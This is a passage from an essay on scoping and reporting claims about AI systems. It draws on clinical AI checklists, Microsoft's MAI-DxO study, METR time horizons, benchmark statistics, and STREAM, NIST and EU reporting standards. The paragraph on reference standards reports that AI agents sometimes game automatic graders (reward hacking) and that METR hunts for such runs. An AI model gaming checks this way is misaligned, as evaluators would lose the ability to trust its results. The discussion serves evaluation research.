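| Who judged the answers, and how | 7d Assessors' qualifications, instructions and agreement; 8a–8c Labelling, including by other models | Reference standard and evaluation procedure |
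| Errors | 7a Presence and type of errors | Potentially harmful answers |

Archiving the answers is particularly useful because other researchers can then grade them and check the experts' judgements, even after the provider has replaced the model. They still can't check whether the chatbot would have given the same answers on another day.

### What studies of language models disclose

A systematic review of chatbot health advice, cited in the study of visual field questions, found that researchers varied widely in how they reported model versions, query dates, technical settings and prompts. Two studies may therefore appear to disagree only because they tested different models under the same name.

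In kidney medicine, *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* scored 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM. Most adequately described their background and objectives, but they often left out how they had set up and prompted the model and often described their data incompletely. Few addressed fairness or practical use. The radiology review also judged reporting insufficient. As with the older prediction models, authors tend to report why they did a study more fully than the details that limit its conclusions. Many of the nephrology studies were probably too early to have used TRIPOD-LLM, so these scores are a baseline rather than a test of the guideline.

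Some newer papers limit their conclusions much more explicitly. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which followed CHART in its design and reporting, applies its findings only to answers collected "during a defined query window". It warns readers not to treat these findings as permanent rankings of the models or as evidence about patients' outcomes. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots over five days. All five gave some unsafe or potentially misleading advice. The study did not detect an overall difference in safety between them, but it explains that this does not establish that they are equally safe, because the confidence intervals were wide and the chatbots might have answered differently if asked again.

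These are good examples of scoped claims, although cautious researchers may simply be more likely to choose CHART.

The larger weakness is that many of these studies do not involve patients. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, which includes a completed CHART checklist, tested five models on 20 questions that the researchers derived from clinical guidelines. Each question had a single clear purpose, whereas a worried person might combine three questions, leave out an important symptom and misname a drug. The earlier experiment with volunteers showed that chatbots that do well on prepared questions can do much worse when ordinary people write the prompts. A completed checklist helps readers see who wrote the questions, but it does not make results on 20 prepared questions evidence of how the models would perform with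 patients.

### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

In October 2026, *Science* published a study in which Microsoft's AI system MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult medical cases, compared with 36% for physicians. MAI-DxO is a scaffold, meaning prompts and control software wrapped around a language model. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's 2025 announcement of an earlier version of the work, describes the system as turning any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians. The panel can ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, and it checks its own costs and reasoning.

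The difficult cases were 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors write up such cases because they are unusual or instructive, so they are a poor sample of the people who visit a clinic. Every case also has a final diagnosis for the system to find, so the 83% doesn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in someone who was well. A second set of cases, from hospital records, was closer to ordinary emergency care.

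In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the simulation they built from these cases. The diagnostician starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, argues that this is closer to real practice than evaluations that present all the information at once. This is an improvement, since deciding what to ask is much of a doctor's work. But the information comes from software called the gatekeeper, which makes up a realistic result if the diagnostician orders a test that the case report does not include. Nobody examined a patient, and no patient had to wait for a scan or undergo an unnecessary biopsy.

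The outcome was whether each answer matched the published diagnosis. A second piece of software, the judge, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. The judge follows written prompts, so anyone interpreting the 83% needs to know how well its scores agree with doctors' scores. The early version describes the judge as clinically validated. Authors following item 8c of TRIPOD-LLM report the characteristics of any model that labels data, for the same reason that STARD-AI covers the people who apply a reference standard.

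The comparison group was individual generalist physicians. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports their results with and without textbooks and online references, and the two sets of results differ greatly.

| Cases and comparison | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
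| Difficult cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

The second row is the fairer test on the difficult cases, because doctors can normally look things up. They can also ask colleagues, and a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams usually handle such cases in hospitals. A generalist who scores 36% alone might in practice recognise that a case is unusual and refer the patient, but the simulation did not score referrals. But no single specialist covers every field in the *New England Journal* cases, so researchers would have to choose the right specialist for each case or test a whole team. The emergency result is probably more relevant to everyday care, and the system's lead there was smaller but still large.

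Chance is a minor concern, because the margin of error on the 83% would be about 4 percentage points either way if all 304 cases counted. Leakage is harder to rule out, because the case reports are published and the model may have been trained on them. To check, readers need to compare the reports' dates with the end of the model's training. Nori and colleagues also say that published results combine the benchmark's "validation" and test cases. If Microsoft's researchers used the validation cases for tuning, the result on the test cases alone would be a better measure.

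### The scoped claim and the announcement

A conclusion that fits the evidence might read:

"In a simulation based on 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached a diagnosis that an automated judge accepted in 83% of cases. Generalist physicians working alone did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. Software generated some of the test results. We did not compare the system with specialists or teams, or measure effects on patients."

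This version still needs the name and version of the language model inside MAI-DxO. The 85.5% score in the 2025 announcement came from MAI-DxO running OpenAI's o3. The scaffold improved every model Microsoft tried, but a hospital using it with another model could not assume the same accuracy.

Microsoft called its October announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence usually means ability far beyond that of the best human experts, but the study did not include the best experts on these cases. According to Park, Microsoft described the tool as up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors in diagnosing rare diseases and emergencies. That figure, allowing for rounding, comes from the first row of the table, where the doctors could not look anything up. In emergencies, the ratio was 1.7. Park also reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the result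 an important step towards medical superintelligence.

In Microsoft's defence, "building" can describe an ambition, and the company also published the less flattering comparison with doctors who had references and is releasing the evaluation code. But the title is bolder than 2025's "The Path to Medical Superintelligence", even though the best score on the *New England Journal* cases was already 85.5% then. The new emergency cases broaden the evidence but don't justify the word "superintelligence" either.

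The study's authors include Xiaoxuan Liu, lead author of CONSORT-AI, and Viknesh Sounderajah, lead author of STARD-AI, so the gap between the study and the announcement is unlikely to come from ignorance of the checklists, which don't govern a company's headlines.

News coverage narrowed the claim in some ways and widened it in others. The opening sentence of Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) specified general physicians and complex cases, but described a tool that "diagnoses patients" and didn't mention the simulation. The summary of Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) did much the same. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gave the setting in its headline with the single word "simulated".

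Some evidence from real cases exists for other systems. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* describes another study in *Science*, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model. Some of the cases were patients from the hospital's emergency department, and the researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission. These patients had real symptoms and records, but doctors had already treated them, so the model's answers could not have helped or harmed them.

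GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* consider current benchmarks inadequate for judging medical superintelligence. They have called for standardised tests, based on specific tasks and the complexity of real care, before hospitals deploy such systems.

Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. A good result would support a claim about how the system performs with real patients at one hospital. To show that the system benefits patients, researchers would need a randomised trial.

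## Which requirements transfer to general-purpose models

MAI-DxO is designed only for diagnosis, but the language model inside it is a general-purpose model offered for many tasks, from translation to programming. Researchers usually test such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and may then conclude that a model is the best at coding or reasons as well as an expert. These claims have a scope, just as a claim about chest x-rays does, and each part of a clinical claim has a counterpart in them.

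| Part of a clinical claim | Counterpart in a model evaluation | Does the clinical requirement transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Dated snapshot of the model | Directly |
| Eligibility criteria and exclusions | Which tasks could enter the test, and how researchers chose among them | Directly |
| Users | The people who wrote the prompts or worked with the model | Directly |
| Setting | Scaffold, tools and compute budget | With a new definition |
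| Reference standard | Answer key or grader | With a new definition |
| Comparator | Human baseline | With a new definition |
| Intended use | The use or decision that the test is meant to inform | With a new definition |
| Representativeness of the target population | Match between the tasks tested and all the tasks the model might meet | No |

### Requirements that carry over directly

CONSORT-AI's requirement to state the model's version is at least as necessary for general-purpose models as it is in medicine. A writer can meet it by naming the snapshot, which is a copy of the model that its developer has frozen and labelled, usually with a date. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published online by the research non-profit METR, has entries for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, all added within about eight months. A writer who reports only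 what "OpenAI's model" achieved could mean any of the five.

Authors can also report task selection as precisely as doctors report patient eligibility. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compares programs that decide which model should handle a request. For each of four benchmarks, it lists the eligible tasks, the number chosen, the selection method and the exclusions. One sample was 60 prompts drawn at random from a benchmark's 36,497 logged prompts. Two others were the first 100 tasks from a filtered list, so the paper warns that they can't represent the full benchmarks and limits every conclusion to the tasks tested.

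The requirement to describe users transfers to any test that involves users, but many tests don't involve them. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) notes that none of its tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person. Its results therefore describe models working alone and may not apply to people working with a model.

### Requirements that need a new definition

A clinic's equipment and workflow exist before a study begins, but researchers evaluating a model build the setting themselves. They choose the scaffold, the tools and the compute budget, which limits how much text the model may generate, how long it may run or how many attempts it gets.

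METR picks a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures that it considers spurious. It then runs the full test and checks whether the model had enough budget. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it is a little like improving the lighting in the Thai eye clinics before measuring how many photographs the software rejects. A company that runs the same model in a less developed scaffold may get worse results, so papers need to report both the set-up and how much effort went into it.

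The number of tries a model is allowed matters in a way that has no close parallel in a clinic. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, for an average of roughly half. If someone let it try each task many times and could recognise a correct answer, its success rate would rise to about two-thirds. Each figure would be accurate only for the number of tries it assumes.

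In evaluations of general-purpose models, the reference standard is an answer key or a grader. For a multiple-choice exam, the key works much like a biopsy result. For longer tasks, the grader may be a program that tests the model's code, a person, or another model. Unlike X-ray software, which cannot tamper with a biopsy, an AI agent can sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. STARD-AI already covers whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test's result. For AI agents, authors should also report whether the system could influence the grader.

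The choice of grader can change the result as much as a new reference standard did for the pneumonia model. METR found that agents scored substantially lower when graders judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks, since code can pass every test and still be too messy to use.

The comparator in a model evaluation is usually a human baseline (the scores or completion times of people who attempted the same tasks) instead of the control group used in a clinical trial. "Human-level" has no fixed meaning until authors specify who those people were and what help they had. The physicians in the MAI-DxO study, for example, did much better with references than without them.

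### Why no benchmark is a random sample of tasks

Item 5a of TRIPOD+AI, which requires a description of how well the data represent the target population, is the requirement that does not transfer to general-purpose models. A hospital has a list of its patients, so researchers testing a sepsis model there can use every admission in a year, or draw 1,000 at random and calculate a margin of error. There is no agreed list of the tasks that people might give a general-purpose model, so no benchmark can be a random sample of those tasks.

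A longer list would not solve this, because people would first have to agree on what counts as one task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. That is reasonable, but another tester could choose a different convention. People would also have to agree on how to weight each task. An average weighted by how often people request each task will be full of emails and homework, while one weighted by economic value might be mostly software and legal work. The list would also keep changing as people learned what models can do.

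Benchmark developers therefore choose tasks for practical reasons. METR mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two, and it prefers self-contained tasks that a computer can score. These choices suit its aim of tracking progress, but they leave out work that requires years of familiarity with a project or whose quality becomes clear only much later. In the January post, METR concedes that the distribution behind its tasks is "not super well-defined".

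Researchers who apply statistics to leaderboards usually assume that this problem doesn't exist. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) treats tasks as independent draws from a common distribution. This lets it correct for the winner's curse, the tendency of the top-ranked model to owe part of its score to luck. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two models out of 173 tied for first place with 79.2%. The paper estimates that luck added 0.9 points, for a corrected score of 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

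The correction is useful, but the 78.3% is an estimate for an endless supply of tasks like those 500, and it doesn't measure how much of a programmer's work resembles them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed independent draws to keep the theory simple, and they found that their corrections changed little when they resampled the tasks in other ways. But all these methods reuse the same 500 tasks, so they can't show how models would do on the kinds of task the benchmark leaves out.

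A company that logs its users' requests could draw a random sample from last month and make a well-founded claim about all of that month's requests. The logs would still omit tasks that people never tried because they expected the model to fail.

REFORMS sets a more realistic requirement than item 5a because it lets researchers choose a population that fits their data. For a general-purpose model, that population could be a named benchmark or one company's requests in one month, but not "real-world tasks" in general.

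### The margin of error for new kinds of task

A hypothetical benchmark has five groups of similar tasks, with 200 items in each. A model scores 90% on summaries, 80% on translation, 70% on programming, 60% on legal questions and 30% on reading charts, for an average of 66%.

If the claim is only about these five families, the uncertainty comes from the choice of items, because 200 other translation questions would have given a slightly different score. For a family with score p, the variance is p(1 − p) ÷ 200. Adding the five variances, dividing by 25 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

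Suppose the claim is about the whole pool of task families from which the developers drew these five. Another draw might have included medical questions or spreadsheets instead of charts. The five scores have a standard deviation of 23 points, so the standard error of their mean is about 10 points (23/√5).

| | Claim about these five families | Claim about the pool of families |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.3 points | 10 points |
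| 95% confidence interval | 63% to 69% | 37% to 95% |
| Standard error with 800 items per family | 0.7 points | 10 points |
| Standard error with 20 families of 200 items | 0.7 points | 5 points |

The second interval is especially wide because five families are too few to estimate the spread well. Writing more items would barely narrow it, because the score on charts would still be about 30%. Only more families would narrow it much, and the last row assumes that their scores would be as spread out as those of the first five.

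Running the model repeatedly doesn't help with this either. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks and 100 attempts at each, where the chance of success on a task could be anything from 0% to 100%. Treating the 2,000 attempts as separate tasks would typically give a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but it would be about 6 points with the correct count of 20 tasks.

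Clinical researchers face the same problem with hospitals, which are clusters in the same way that task families are. A report that followed TRIPOD+AI's items on clusters, 12d and 23b, would include all five scores and the spread between them. Readers could then see that the 66% average describes none of the families well, and that it would fall to about 53% for someone who spent half their time on charts.

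The 10-point figure is valid only if the developers drew the families at random from the pool. If they chose families where the model does well, the average is too high by an unknown amount, and the standard error does not measure this bias.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurements are an example of how to scope a claim. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

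METR calculates a horizon in steps. It first pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the influence of very slow attempts. METR then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

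probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β controls how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which that probability is one half.

The result belongs to the tasks as much as to the model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define a horizon formally as the human time of tasks from a particular distribution that an AI solves with a given probability. A horizon with no named set of tasks is therefore undefined. The November figure supports a sentence like this:

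"METR's tasks are mostly software work that a computer can score. The best public model in November 2026 would succeed about half the time at those that take a skilled newcomer to the project about 27 hours. It worked alone, in a scaffold that METR chose."

A complete version would also name the snapshot and the scaffold, and give a confidence interval. METR's intervals can be very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally.

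Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. METR's suite at the time had 228 tasks in about 80 families. To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly resamples the families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon each time. This follows the same logic as the 10-point standard error.

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also tried leaving out the 34 public tasks, in case models had trained on them. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from five optimisation tasks, a type of work the model is unusually good at. Anthropic, its developer, said it had not trained the model on the public tasks.

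The human times are uncertain too. In a post on the January version of the suite, METR (2026) reports that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most human times in the new November suite are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the earlier data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

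The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that reanalysis. If METR overestimated every human time by half, all the horizons would be too long by the same proportion, but they would still double at the same rate. The claim about the speed of progress is therefore better supported than the claim that models have reached 27 hours. But a doubling does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

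Changing any part of the scoped sentence can change the number a great deal:

- **Success rate.** METR's March note implies that the horizon of Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour at 80% success, compared with 12 hours at 50%.
- **Domain.** METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.
- **Outcome.** METR also had models design new AI evaluations, which a computer cannot score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of them useful.

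Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how well models do the work that staff at OpenAI and Google assign them. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. This is strong evidence against applying METR's results to everyday work inside those companies. METR measured different tasks, however, so the comparison does not show that its chart is wrong, and the paper's title overclaims much as the forecasts Naam criticises do.

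### Objections to the transfer

For a general-purpose model, the item on intended use can become an item on the use that the test's tasks represent, because people run tests for a reason even when the model has no single intended use. METR, for example, gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of AI acting autonomously. Epoch AI, a research group, wanted to know whether models could do its employees' work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. An employer with different work would need to run its own test, just as Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to do for sepsis.

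Models also change faster than journals publish. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to 12. A journal article on the older model might have been out of date before reviewers read it. This is a good argument against writing a full clinical-style report for every snapshot. METR's results page suggests a less laborious method, in which testers describe the tasks and procedure once and add a short, dated entry for each model.

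Results for superseded models also remain somewhat useful. METR needed dated results for such models to measure a trend, and organisations don't always upgrade promptly, as with the first Epic Sepsis Model.

The objection that the most influential claims appear in announcements and news stories, which no journal editor checks, is harder to answer. AI researchers have begun to write reporting standards for these evaluations, but people can still leave out a report's stated limits when they repeat its findings. METR's page explains at length what a time horizon does not mean. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) explains that METR assesses software development, but then tells readers that "AI is getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. That claim omits the restriction to software and equates a doubling in task length with a doubling in ability.

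Coverage of the November results kept more of the scope. Newsroom America's headline contrasts gains on "verifiable tasks" with weaker judgment. Faisal's headline also mentions that AI fails "the judgment test", but it omits the 50% success rate and turns 27 hours, about three and a half working days, into a week. Coverage may have improved because METR had tested judgment and found a weakness, which gave journalists a result to report. Headlines may be more likely to include a measured limit than a caveat, though two headlines are very little evidence.

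Finally, narrow wording could undersell a model with real general ability. If a model did well on nearly everything anyone tried, a report that mentioned only "these 228 tasks" would leave that out. SPIN-PM counts unfair dismissal of a model as spin for a similar reason. But researchers can test for breadth by sampling more kinds of task. If the five families in the invented benchmark had scored 72, 69, 66, 63 and 60%, the average would still be 66%, but the standard error for the pool of families would be about 2 points instead of 10. That would justify a much broader claim, provided the developers had not picked families that were all alike. METR has some evidence of this kind. It found similar exponential growth in several domains outside software, although the horizons themselves differed greatly.

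Some claims about ability don't need a representative sample. One correct proof or working cyberattack shows that a model can produce it, whatever the model's average score. Ruling out an ability is much harder, because a model that fails every hacking task in a test might still succeed with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a different kind of target. A developer who claims that a model is incapable of an attack therefore needs to specify the scaffold, budget and kind of target the claim covers.

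## What reporting standards for general-purpose models already require

AI companies usually make claims like this in system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models. In a card, a company might report a model's scores on tests of hacking or virology, then conclude that it can release the model safely. Independent researchers have written a reporting standard for one part of these cards, a US agency has drafted broader guidance, and the EU has set out reporting duties under its AI law.

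### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, such as whether it could help a novice produce a pathogen. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, Stanford and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies, but do not describe a Delphi survey or a vote.

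Most parts of a scoped claim have at least one criterion.

| Part of the claim | What developers report under STREAM |
|---|---|
| Intended use of the test | 1(i) Who might misuse the model, how, and with which of its abilities |
| Cases | 1(iii) An example question; 2(i) The number of questions, and how developers chose any subset |
| System version | 3(i) The version tested; 3(ii) Active safeguards |
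| Setting | 3(iii) Prompts, tools, scaffold and computing limits |
| Reference standard | 2(iii) The answer key; 2(iv) and 2(v) Human or automated graders |
| Comparator | 5(i) The human baseline, including people's qualifications, time and resources |

Some of these criteria go further than their clinical counterparts. Under criterion 3(i), for example, developers state whether they tested the version they released and, if not, estimate the difference in ability between the two. They report active safeguards because a model that refuses every question about pathogens will score zero even if it could answer them correctly without the safeguards.

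All this information has to be in the system card itself. A company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

STREAM also has criteria on how developers reach their conclusions. Under criterion 1(ii), developers state which scores would be evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those thresholds before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the invented example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. Because the test is easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it.

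The first inference holds only if the testers drew out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Criterion 3(iii) therefore covers the prompts, tools and number of attempts in detail.

Under STREAM's criterion 6(i), developers connect their overall conclusion to the evidence, and under 6(ii), they state what results would have changed it. A company that has written "we would have called this model high-risk if it had beaten experts on two of these tests" will find it harder to explain away such a result. But neither criterion forbids a weak conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet the standard even if its evaluations or risk assessments were "highly flawed", and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

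### What three system cards left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored three system cards from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers independently assessed most of the tests, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini card. All three researchers then settled disagreements together and invited the companies to object.

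The overall tally covers 23 criteria, probably because several of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. At least one card fully met each of eight criteria, and at least one partly met each of another eight. No card met the remaining seven.

Scores for individual tests were lower than this combined result. For any one test, the Gemini card fully or partly met no more than five of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude card no more than 11 of 23. The o3 card met 11 of 20 for one test but only eight of 22 for another, so reporting varied even within one document.

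None of the three cards included:

- an example question from a test;
- full details of elicitation;
- the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

The missing examples matter most for private tests. Anthropic's card described a set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether answering them required planning or only recalling facts.

Changing the test's format can also change the conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The o3 card stated the format but not how it might affect the result, though SecureBio had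 not yet published its recommendation when the card came out.

In its model card, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. For one test, however, they compared the model's score on the easier version with experts' scores on the harder one, which probably favors the model. They disclose the difference in versions in a note under the chart.

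The audit is a baseline, not a test of whether STREAM works, because all three cards came out before the standard. The auditors also helped write STREAM, and they chose cards that were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reporting was probably worse. The cards are now about a year and a half old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was improving. No one seems to have published a comparable score for 2026 system cards.

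### An audit of 445 benchmarks

Even a complete system card can't support a broad claim if the benchmark behind the claim measures something narrower. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined it in 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks.

The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then removed clearly irrelevant papers. Twenty-nine experts made the final selection and answered a set of questions about each benchmark.

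| What the papers did | Share of 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

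Although 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means researchers took tasks from whatever data were easily available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on its questions does not predict how the model would handle larger numbers. A claim about "mathematical ability" based on that score would be too broad, even if the researchers reported every detail of the test.

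The reviewers had to use judgement. On the 46 papers that two of them assessed, their average kappa was 0.52, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The smaller differences in the table may therefore mean little, but disagreement alone is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16%. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including private tests like Anthropic's 33 questions.

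Bean and colleagues offer their own checklist, which requires authors to specify the scope of the ability they measure and acknowledge what they excluded. They recommend publishing the checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for each skipped item.

Together, the two audits suggest that authors most often omit how well the tasks represent the claimed ability, how uncertain the score is, exactly how they set up the model, and what evidence would change their conclusion. Clinical researchers likewise tend to omit how the people they studied differ from the target population.

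### NIST's draft guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement standards but cannot make AI companies follow them. On 30 January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary, voluntary practices, mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

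The first part is the most relevant to scope. Evaluators define an objective and then select a benchmark that fits it, so they should know what they want to conclude before they see a score. Researchers at Princeton University argued in a comment on the draft that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Measuring reliability would help with claims about agents like the GPT-5 agent METR tested, whose results on many tasks varied between attempts.

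Public comments closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version. In November, the same centre, now called CAISSI, released a draft on another type of study, which measures how much access to AI improves people's performance. Comments on that draft are open until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

AI 800-3, a companion report on statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider pool of questions they represent. The news site ExecutiveGov notes that the two may differ and need separate calculations. NIST tested its method on 22 models and three benchmarks. Evaluators who use the method have to decide which kind of accuracy they are claiming, much like the developers of the invented benchmark with five families of tasks.

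A network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the EU, now called NAAIMES, has also issued guidance. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026) announced the network's first best practice document in July. That document (NAAIMES, 2026) explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so evaluators could follow all of it and still claim that a good score on one benchmark proves general reasoning ability.

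### The EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply with parts of the AI Act, an EU law. The European Commission appointed independent experts from industry, universities and policymaking to lead the drafting, and published the Code on 10 July 2025. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led work on the safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool. A company that doesn't sign it still has to obey the Act, but can show compliance another way.

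Under the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories keep up-to-date documentation for each model and give relevant information to companies that build products with it. This could help a hospital software company learn which version of a model it is using and what the developer intended the model for.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out the more demanding duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Before releasing such a model, signatories write a Model Report for the Commission's AI Office. For each relevant evaluation, they describe the tasks, scoring and elicitation, and compare the scores with human baselines where applicable. They also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

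In the same report, signatories justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The Code therefore covers all three kinds of information missing from the system cards in the audit. However, signatories send the full report to the AI Office, not to the public. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details.

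The Code limits conclusions more than STREAM or NIST's draft does, because signatories commit not to release a model unless they have found its risks acceptable. But each company sets its own criteria for "acceptable". The Code also generally requires state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test their models, unless an exemption applies. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a company can skip external testing if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Similar benchmark scores are part of the evidence for the second exemption, so a company can apply a safety conclusion about one model to another even if the benchmarks' construct validity is in doubt.

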